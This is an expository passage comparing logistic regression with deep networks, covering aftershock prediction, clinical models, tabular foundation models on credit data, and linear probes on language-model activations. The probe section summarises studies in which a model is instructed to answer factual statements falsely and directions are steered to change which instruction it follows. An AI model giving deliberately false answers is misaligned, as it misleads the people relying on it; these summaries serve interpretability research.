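To get an interval for the difference in AUC, the analyst resamples the held-out borrowers and subtracts one model's AUC from the other's on each resample. This interval leaves out the variation from fitting to a different training sample, so with few loans the analyst should also repeat the whole comparison on several splits. The scores from five-fold cross-validation aren't five independent results, because their training sets overlap.

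Research papers often skip these steps. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, reviewed 77 papers and found that only 47% compared the network with any baseline. When the baseline was another machine learning method, it may have been tuned less than the network.

Some test sets were also tiny. One widely cited network had a perfect score of 1 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, but its test set contained only two. The score was the share of events predicted minus the share of false alarms, so chance gives 0. When Mignan and Broccardo applied a simple statistical rule to repeated sets of ten simulated cases, the rule's score ranged from −0.4 to 1.0 from set to set.

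### Predicting where aftershocks occur

In a 2018 *Nature* paper, DeVries and colleagues used a deep network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells and labelled a cell 1 if it contained at least one aftershock. The network's 12 inputs described how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock at each cell. Six were the absolute values of the components of the stress change, and the other six were the negatives of those values, which added no information.

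The network had 12 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units each, and one output, for a total of 13,451 weights and intercepts. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the Coulomb failure criterion, the standard physical theory of how one earthquake triggers another.

Mignan and Broccardo found that two much smaller networks with the same inputs matched the larger network's AUC of 0.85. One had a single hidden layer of 30 units (421 parameters), and the other had two hidden layers of eight units each (185 parameters).

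*One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reports that a logistic regression with two parameters, a weight and an intercept, matched the deep network's AUC of 0.85. The regression's only feature was the sum of the absolute stress changes. The 2018 paper had already reported that this sum alone had about the same AUC as the network. A one-feature logistic regression with a positive weight ranks the cells in the same order as the feature does, so it must have the same AUC as the feature.

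A second logistic regression reached 0.86 without any stress calculations. Its features were the logarithms of the cell's distance from the rupture and of the slip, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved:

log-odds of an aftershock = β₀ − β₁ ln(distance) + β₂ ln(slip)

Raising e to the power of both sides gives

odds = e^β₀ × slip^β₂ / distance^β₁

In the logistic regression, the odds of an aftershock fall with distance as a power law. If β₁ were 2, doubling the distance would cut the odds to a quarter. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become less likely with distance roughly as a power law, so they could compare the fitted weight with earlier work. They could not do the same with the network's 13,451 parameters.

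The features explain much of the result. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the stress change, which leaves mainly the distance from the rupture and the size of the earthquake. A network can't recover information missing from its inputs, so this case doesn't show that depth would be useless with richer data. Mignan and Broccardo support using deep learning on raw recordings of seismic waves.

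The difference between 0.85 and 0.86 is also weak evidence that the logistic regression is better. The data had about 131,000 cells, but they came from only 199 earthquakes, or around 660 cells each. If prediction errors within an earthquake had a correlation of 0.1, all these cells would estimate the average error no more precisely than about 2,000 independent cells would. An analyst comparing the models should put each earthquake entirely in the training set or the test set, and resample whole earthquakes to get a confidence interval for the difference.

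Brendan Meade, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, published a one-page response in the same issue of *Nature*, *Reply to: One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Meade, 2019). The original work can reasonably be defended, because the 2018 team used the network's result to look for simple stress measures that performed as well, and those measures predicted aftershocks far better than the Coulomb criterion. But once such a measure is known, the network adds nothing to the AUC.

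### What the clinical studies found

For several years, the main evidence on medical data was a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues. It found no average gain in AUC from machine learning across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, according to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Machine learning here included neural networks as well as random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees.

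The review is now mainly of historical interest. It predates today's pretrained networks, 56 of its 71 studies didn't report calibration, and more than half didn't clearly report how they tuned their models. The studies were also often small, with a median of eight events per feature (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*). With so few events per feature, estimation error could easily cancel any benefit from a more flexible model.

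Hu and colleagues argue that logistic regression tends to suit clinical tables because they are small and noisy, with few features and roughly linear effects. Their article is a viewpoint with no new measurements. They also cite a 2023 review in which 73% of the logistic models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues used simulation to test whether the sample size recommended for logistic regression was enough for tree-based methods. They took the features of 217,216 patients with acute heart problems and 54,081 with heart failure, then generated outcomes from a known model so they could measure the average distance between predicted and true risks.

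Each method had one test in which its own kind of model generated the outcomes. Even with that advantage, boosted trees needed two to three times the recommended sample, and random forests and bagging, a similar method, missed the target even with 12 times the recommended sample. When the outcomes came from a model that matched none of the methods, both boosted trees and a logistic regression without interactions reached the target with 12 times the recommended sample, so a large sample can make up for a moderately wrong model form.

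These results are for trees, and deep networks may need different amounts of data. The software also calculated the random forests' probabilities from the share of trees that voted for each outcome, which may explain some of their error.

Recent clinical reviews report small average differences in AUC between regression and machine learning models. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict when reopening a blocked artery won't help a stroke patient. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies with different patients, so the means are not directly comparable. One would expect the wide range for machine learning from flexible models fitted and tested on small samples.

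*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, includes a British study of 227,087 cases. The new models in that study had an AUC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, the successor to the EuroSCORE model described earlier. The comparison favours the new models because the researchers fitted them to the British data, while EuroSCORE II kept its old weights. Some of the 0.01 gain may therefore come from newer data rather than the type of model. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression had the highest AUC of the main models, though the others were close.

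### How pretraining changes the small-data case

A conventional network starts with random weights and learns only from the lender's loans. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many other tables, and it predicts on a new table without retraining. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs.

The training tables can be entirely artificial. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) describes how developers generate them with random relationships, varying the number of features, the share that are categorical, and other properties. The network receives outcomes for only some rows of each table, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy of its predictions for the rest. The second version of TabPFN was trained on more than nine million such tables.

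To use the finished model, the lender supplies its past loans, with their outcomes, together with a new applicant. The network returns a probability in a single pass and its parameters don't change. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the last step in the current version is a weighted average of past outcomes:

p = Σ αᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise. The αᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the past borrowers whose internal representations best match the applicant's. The model averages several such sums. As with the kernel classifier described earlier, each αᵢ applies to a past borrower, so a validator can't learn from the αᵢ how debt or missed payments affect the risk.

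Pretraining helps with small samples for much the same reason as an L2 penalty, which builds in the assumption that large weights are unlikely. Pretraining on the artificial tables builds in far more detailed assumptions about which relationships are likely, so the lender needs fewer loans to identify the right one. If the lender's data look nothing like the artificial tables, those assumptions can make the predictions worse.

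The raw parameter count is again a poor guide to accuracy. The first TabPFN had 26 million parameters and performed well on tables of up to 1,000 rows. The second handled 10,000 rows with 7 million parameters. TabPFN-3 has 53 million and handles up to a million rows, but the lender did not have to estimate any of them from its own data.

### How large the gap is on credit data

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. They tuned the conventional methods and ran the foundation models with their default settings. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets. The table gives the averages for six of the methods.

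| Method | AUC | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.389 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.414 |
| T2G-Former (best conventional network by AUC) | 0.749 | 0.414 |
| Standard multilayer network | 0.740 | 0.470 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.446 |
| Original TabPFN | 0.703 | 0.446 |

The original TabPFN ranked borrowers less accurately than logistic regression, so its advantage came with later versions. Five of the 15 conventional networks, including the standard one, ranked borrowers better than logistic regression but had a worse log-loss, so a lender that needs probabilities shouldn't choose a network on its AUC alone.

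Baesens and colleagues cut large datasets down to fewer rows and, in separate experiments, removed defaults until they were rare. They report that foundation models gained most when loans were few or defaults were rare. This holds against CatBoost, but the gap to logistic regression followed a different pattern.

| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression | TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression |
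|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 full datasets | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 | 0.050 |
| 9 datasets cut to 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 | 0.027 |
| 6 datasets with 15% defaults | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 | 0.067 |
| The same 6 with 0.25% defaults | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.029 |

As defaults became rarer, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.01 to 0.035, but its lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.067 to 0.029. Approximation and estimation error would explain this pattern. Logistic regression leaves out curves and interactions, which limits its accuracy when there are enough defaults to estimate them. When defaults are few, no method can estimate them well, and logistic regression loses less accuracy because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

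The results for rare defaults are also noisy. The smallest of the six datasets starts with 30,000 loans, and at a default rate of 0.25% it has only about 59 defaults left, or 12 in each test set. All the reduced datasets came from large portfolios, which may differ from portfolios that are small to begin with.

The benchmark probably overstates how far a carefully built logistic regression would fall behind. The researchers did not test logistic regression with splines or hand-picked interactions, which could close part of the 0.050 gap. For datasets with more than 99 features, they also replaced the features with at most 99 weighted combinations of them, so a logistic regression fitted to those combinations no longer has one weight per original feature.

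TabPFN-3 did worse than logistic regression on average calibration. It predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, or 142 unexpected defaults in a portfolio of 10,000 loans. Logistic regression's average error was only 0.08 points, as expected from the earlier check on its intercept. TabPFN-3 still had the best log-loss, so its individual probabilities were better overall, and a lender could correct its average prediction by adjusting the intercept on held-out loans.

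Calibration is harder to judge in clinical data because nobody knows a patient's true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) therefore used a simulation with known risks, and reached the conclusion in its title. According to the paper, earlier clinical studies found TabPFN well calibrated in some settings but less so for rare outcomes.

### Datasets where simpler models did as well

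Peroni and colleagues published results for 21 datasets of at most 10,000 rows from TabArena, a standard collection of tables. They ran every method with its default settings and used a single TabPFN v2 model instead of the usual average of several. Logistic regression had a higher AUC than TabPFN v2 on two of the 21 datasets. The table shows those two and three of the others.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | TabPFN v2 |
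|---|---|---|
| MIC (complications after a heart attack) | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| Blood transfusion | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| German credit | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| Customer churn | 0.820 | 0.926 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 0.552 | 0.955 |

The differences between the models on blood transfusion and German credit were well within the variation between repeated splits, which was about 0.02 to 0.03. On these two datasets, a clinic or lender would lose little or no accuracy by choosing the readable logistic regression. The difference on customer churn was far too large to be explained by variation between splits.

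On the bankruptcy data, logistic regression's AUC of 0.552 is close to chance, although several tree-based methods scored above 0.93 on the same features. Company accounts often contain extreme ratios, which can ruin an untuned logistic regression. The gap of 0.40 may therefore reflect the default settings more than the limits of a weighted sum.

Pretraining can also fail on easy problems. On a dataset labelled NFL in a second collection, logistic regression and three tree-based methods had an AUC of 1.000, but TabPFN v2 scored 0.595. A perfect score suggests data leakage, but the result still shows that a foundation model can miss a pattern that logistic regression finds. This is a good reason to run both.

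A very small network can also match a large pretrained one. In *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting advanced liver scarring: a network with 354 parameters, a pretrained TabPFN with 7.2 million, and FIB-4, a fixed formula that doctors calculate from age and three blood measurements. The training data came from 486 patients in China, and the test patients came from two other countries.

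| Model | AUC in Malaysia | AUC in India |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| TabPFN | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| FIB-4 formula | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The two test groups had only 244 patients between them, so the small network's leads of 0.02 over the formula in Malaysia and 0.01 over TabPFN in India are weak evidence. The comparison did not include a logistic regression, but Angelakis and colleagues cite earlier work on the same patients in which one using routine medical markers outperformed FIB-4.

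The largest collection of results, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also has no logistic regression. It tested boosted trees and conventional networks on 3,030 datasets, and TabPFN on the 1,815 small enough for it. No type of model was consistently best. A lender therefore has to compare logistic regression with a deep network on its own loans rather than rely on published averages.

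### Replacing a network's layers with a linear map

If much of the useful structure in tables is simple, a deep pretrained network may not need all its layers. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested this in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, using eight tabular foundation models and 171 datasets. Each model has 12 to 24 similar groups of layers, called blocks. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced a run of consecutive blocks with an affine map, which computes each internal number as a weighted sum plus a constant. They fitted the map by linear regression to reproduce the output of the removed blocks as closely as possible, without using any outcomes.

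Replacing half the blocks with a linear map lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002 in every model. TabPFN-3 lost 0.009 on a hospital dataset when only one of its blocks remained. Deleting the blocks without adding the map reduced most of the models to chance, so the blocks did contribute to the predictions, but a linear map could largely reproduce their effect.

Some models and datasets needed more depth. TabPFN v2 lost 0.101 on average when the researchers kept only one block, and losses tended to be larger on bigger datasets. The models that lost least overall had their largest average loss, 0.128, on an artificial dataset whose outcome follows a logical rule. A weighted sum would also fit such a rule poorly, as in the earlier example of two switches.

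The shortened network is faster and needs less memory, but a validator still can't read it like a logistic regression. The linear map acts on internal numbers that have no names, and the layers that produce those numbers are nonlinear. In TabPFN-3, those layers begin by mixing each feature with two others, so even with nearly all the blocks replaced, no single number in the network is the weight on debt.

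## Logistic regression on the internal activations of a network

Researchers can't check the weights of a deep network one by one, as they can with the loan model, so they often fit a logistic regression, called a probe, to the network's internal activations. The probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations predicts something of interest, such as whether a statement is true. Recent probes are mostly fitted to language models.

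### Building a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels, records the activations at one layer, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the labels from those activations. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model.

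In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. Both models usually answer better if they write out their reasoning first. For each token of that reasoning, the researchers copied the activations at one layer into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations 1 if the second run gave the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The probe predicted this label from the activations alone.

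They standardised the activations, applied an L2 penalty to all the weights except the intercept, and chose the penalty strength using only the training data. They kept all activations from one question in the same fold, just as a lender should keep all of a borrower's loans together. On held-out questions, the average AUC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

Only 17% of LLaMA's copied activations led to the right answer, so the probe's training set was balanced to contain equal numbers of successes and failures. Balancing hardly affects the AUC, but it raises the predicted log-odds by about ln(0.83/0.17), or 1.6. A prediction of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.17. Balanced training sets are common in this field, so a validator should check for balancing before reading a probe's output as a probability.

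### Weights without names

The loss is still convex, and with an L2 penalty the fit is reproducible. But LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and none of them is labeled. Nobody can say in advance whether the weight on activation 2,731 should be positive, so a validator can't list the expected signs.

So many features also make separation likely. By the earlier threshold of one feature for every two observations, a probe with 4,096 features could separate even random labels on fewer than about 8,000 balanced examples. Perfect training accuracy on so few examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has detected a real pattern.

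Researchers can try to interpret a probe's weights by translating them into words. At its last layer, a language model converts activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers can apply the same conversion to the weights. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using probes that predict whether a step of written reasoning is needed to reach the right answer. The highest-scoring tokens were meaningless at every layer and for every model. At one layer, they included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon".

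The probes may have found something despite this failure, since the idea of a necessary step may not correspond to any word. The weights also include components that cancel noise, and these could obscure a meaningful direction.

### Weight vectors and mean differences

Suppressors are a bigger problem in a probe than in the loan model, because thousands of correlated activations give the probe many ways to cancel noise. Researchers who want to know how two classes differ inside a network therefore often subtract one class's average activations from the other's. The activation pattern, which is the covariance matrix times the weights, should point in nearly the same direction as this mean difference.

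Mehrafarin and Konstas compared all three vectors for 150 probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found an even larger gap. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a developer's request for JSON and a user's request for plain prose, and used probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The similarity between the logistic weights and the mean difference averaged 0.07 across layers, although at their best layers the logistic weights predicted the outcome with 92% accuracy and the mean difference with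 81%.

The two vectors can be nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The 0.80 came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

The penalty may explain part of this range. Suppose the classes are equally large and the activations are centred on zero. With all weights at zero, every prediction is 0.5 and the gradient is −(n/4)(μ₊ − μ₋), where n is the number of examples and μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference. A very strong L2 penalty of strength γ keeps the weights so small that this gradient barely changes, so the minimum is at about

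w = (n / 4γ)(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the limit of a strong penalty, the probe's weight vector points along the difference between the class means. As the penalty weakens, the weights turn away from that direction to cancel noise. Reports of a probe's direction should therefore include its penalty.

### How far the weights move

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the lowest similarity between any two of the five versions. The median was 0.82 for LLaMA's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for both the patterns and the mean differences. Any two of the training sets shared three-quarters of their questions, so the weights would probably have differed more if the sets had shared none. Some of the variation may come from the penalty, which they chose separately for each version.

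Mean differences are also unstable when there is little data. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split 15 topics into two halves, computed a direction from each half and measured how similar the two directions were. Mean differences from the two halves were more similar than logistic weights were in all 23 comparisons. But for Yoruba in one model, the two mean differences had a similarity of only 0.10, even though a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly.

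A stable direction can also represent the wrong thing. Said and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between halves at a layer where the sentiment direction was almost identical to the direction for sentence length.

The penalty also affects which features look important. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, refitted a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "True" or "False". They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in an unpenalised fit with the top 30 under each of three penalties. As the penalty grew, the lists shared 23, 18 and then only 4 features (Jaccard indices of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07), while accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%. Accuracy of 100% means that the classes were separable, so the unpenalised fit had no finite best weights. Tiwari and colleagues dropped the logistic probe from their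 main analysis because its top features were so sensitive to the penalty.

An L1 penalty leaves a probe with far fewer nonzero weights, but correlated activations cause the same problem as debt and repayments. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons signal when a language model is making up an answer. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept the questions it always or never got right. They then used an L1 probe to select from 348,160 neurons. In the table, overlap is the number of neurons that two bootstrap refits both selected, divided by the number that either selected.

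| Questions | Neurons selected | AUC | Average overlap between refits | Selected neurons also ranked top under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 0.820 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.974 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 0.628 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that the probe left out. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes detect false answers, but that the signal also exists outside the selected neurons. Probes trained on one of the three question sets also did better than chance on the other two, although no neuron was selected for all three sets.

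### Comparing a probe with simpler classifiers

Nobody can check a probe's weights against prior knowledge, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. The simplest is to measure how well a classifier does without any activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes such a classifier for comparison with a probe that detects unsafe prompts. Both are logistic regressions, but the classifier uses word counts instead of activations. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both such a text classifier and a rule that always predicts the most common class.

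A classifier that uses only the text can be hard for a probe to outperform. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that classifiers using only words and word pairs detected toxic text and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was right 63.6% of the time about which of ten emotions a text described, compared with 54.6% for word counts and 10% for chance.

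Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed such baselines for four influential studies. One concerned a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Garg's baseline used who had placed each disc but ignored flips. The table gives results from Garg, the emotion study, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues. The baseline in Balp-Straffon and colleagues used only the type of conflict and the wording style of the instructions.

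| What the probe predicts | Accuracy without activations | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion described in a text | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Which of two conflicting instructions the model follows | 80% | 97% |
| Age, gender, education or status of a user | 92–98% | 94–98% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 49% | 97% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 80% | 74% |
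| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% |

The two Othello rows describe the same board. A weighted sum of the activations recovers it well only if the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, so a poor result may mean only that the researcher chose unsuitable labels. For the user attributes, language models role-played the conversations so as to reveal the attributes. Because the text itself revealed them, the probes can't settle whether the model represents them internally.

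Garg suggests reporting the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

(probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With a ceiling of 1, the truth probe gets (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. The first Othello probe gets −30%.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks. A probe can only show that the network has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Nikankin and colleagues compared their probes, which were at least 80% accurate, with another language model that read the same reasoning and was at most 60% accurate. But they trained the probes on labelled examples and didn't train the other model on them, so part of the gap may come from that training.

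### Control labels and transfer

A probe may also rely on a shortcut, a pattern in the data that has little to do with the question. Researchers test for this by training the same probe on false labels. The simplest test shuffles all the labels, which reduced the emotion probe to 10.6%. Shuffling can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but not a shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label.

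In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a token's position. As a control, they shuffled the labels only among tokens at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.55 for LLaMA, against 0.84 for the real labels, so position explains little of the result.

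A probe should also work on data from another source. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, and the probes beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings for each model. For LLaMA, though, the average AUC fell from 0.84 on a probe's own task to 0.66 on the others. In *U-Space* (2026), probes that scored between 75% and 82% on one set of questions often failed on another. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports similar failures for probes that estimate a language learner's level from an essay.

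A probe's lower score on new data doesn't always mean the network represents the data less well. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then gave them noisier studies. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² any method could achieve also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe achieved about 80% of the possible improvement in both cases.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of named features

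A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it by reading the texts in which it is most active. If a feature's name is accurate, a validator can again check whether the sign of its weight in the regression makes sense.

The usual way to build a probe from these features, described in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), is to rank them by how much their average activation differs between the two classes, keep the top few and fit a linear probe to those. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses logistic regressions with 1, 20 or 100 features. The 20-feature model is again short enough to print on one page.

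Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features have generally been no more accurate than ordinary probes. The main test is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and factual recall, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). Tiwari and colleagues report that sparse autoencoder features didn't consistently improve on other probes in that test. The features looked better when the researchers pooled them over all the tokens in a text. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

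The survey also describes more positive results from studies that chose features, pooled tokens or built baselines differently. It warns against attributing the disagreement to any one of these choices.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by using artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic probes detected the features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. A gap is unsurprising because only the probes learned from the true labels. Someone who already has labels will usually get better predictions from the ordinary probe, so the reason to use sparse autoencoder features has to be that they come with names.

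The features' names can be wrong. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which features that seemed to represent reasoning often responded to particular words instead. The dictionary also loses some of the signal. In their own experiment, the rewritten activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals.

### What the network itself uses

A successful probe can support three different claims, which need different tests.

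| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | The probe beats simpler classifiers, including on new data |
| The probe uses a particular feature | Removing the feature changes the probe's score |
| The network uses that feature | Removing the feature changes the network's output |

Tiwari and colleagues tested the last two claims together. They told the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as true or false and to answer incorrectly. From earlier work they took a direction that separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features let them split this direction into parts, because an activation vector is roughly the sum of each feature's activation fᵢ times its direction dᵢ. The probe's score is then about

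w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where h is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction and w·dᵢ acts as the weight on feature i. They also ranked the features by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common. The table shows what happened when they removed 16 features at a time.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
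|---|---|---|
| Largest w·d | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by w·d and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features with the largest weights changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but it changed only half as many answers. Ranking by w·d alone ignores how much each feature varies, which is the same mistake as ranking by raw weights in the loan model. The ranking in the third row also uses the features' activations, and removing those features changed close to 18.1% of answers, the share that changed when the researchers removed the probe's whole direction.

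The network therefore uses the direction, though perhaps not for honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covered one layer of one model.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this on four of their conflicts, in which Llama-3.1-8B normally followed the developer 13% of the time. Adding the average of four logistic weight vectors, one per conflict, raised this to 53%. The direction that best separated the outcomes, a mean difference corrected for covariance, raised it to only 16%. These figures exclude garbled responses, which matters because one setting produced repetitive text 98% of the time.

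A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction will change the model's behaviour. Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is unique. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Steering also shows only that the model responds when a direction is added to its activations. A change in behaviour when the direction is removed is better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

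Interventions also need baselines. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine of their selected neurons, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so the choice of neurons accounts for only about one percentage point of the 2.4-point drop.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a much larger effect. For each question, they computed a direction from the activations that had led to the right answer and those that hadn't, then turned the model's activations towards it just before it answered. LLaMA's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 46% to 85%. They needed the correct answers to compute these directions, so the method doesn't yet work on new questions. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. A probe finds what the questions in a task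 have in common, and here that wasn't enough to improve the answers.

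## Deciding whether readable weights are worth a loss of accuracy

Suppose a lender has compared both models fairly on its own loans and found the deep network slightly more accurate. The choice then depends on whether readable weights are worth the lost accuracy. The computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Zachary Lipton have written influential arguments on this question.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

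Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical care, should use models that people can read. The usual alternative is to keep a black box and add a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't be completely faithful to the black box, because then it could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the black box in one case in ten.

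An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features from the model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

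Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose features have a natural meaning. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

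Typing in so many inputs also leads to errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, independently of each other, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. This is an argument for models with few inputs more than for readable ones, because a logistic regression with 130 features would have the same problem.

The argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that try to summarise a whole model. Narrower questions can have exact answers. For example, a lender can find out whether a rejected applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment by changing that input and running the network again. Rudin replies that such answers don't help people combine a score with facts outside the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to consider it separately.

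Recent evidence on accuracy is less favourable to plain logistic regression. TabPFN-3 beat it on all 14 credit datasets described earlier. In *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another pretrained network, three versions of a linear model came 36th, 38th and last among 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. However, Rudin's claim covers every kind of readable model, and benchmarks on fixed datasets leave out the repeated data correction that helped in New York.

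### Lipton's doubts about linear models

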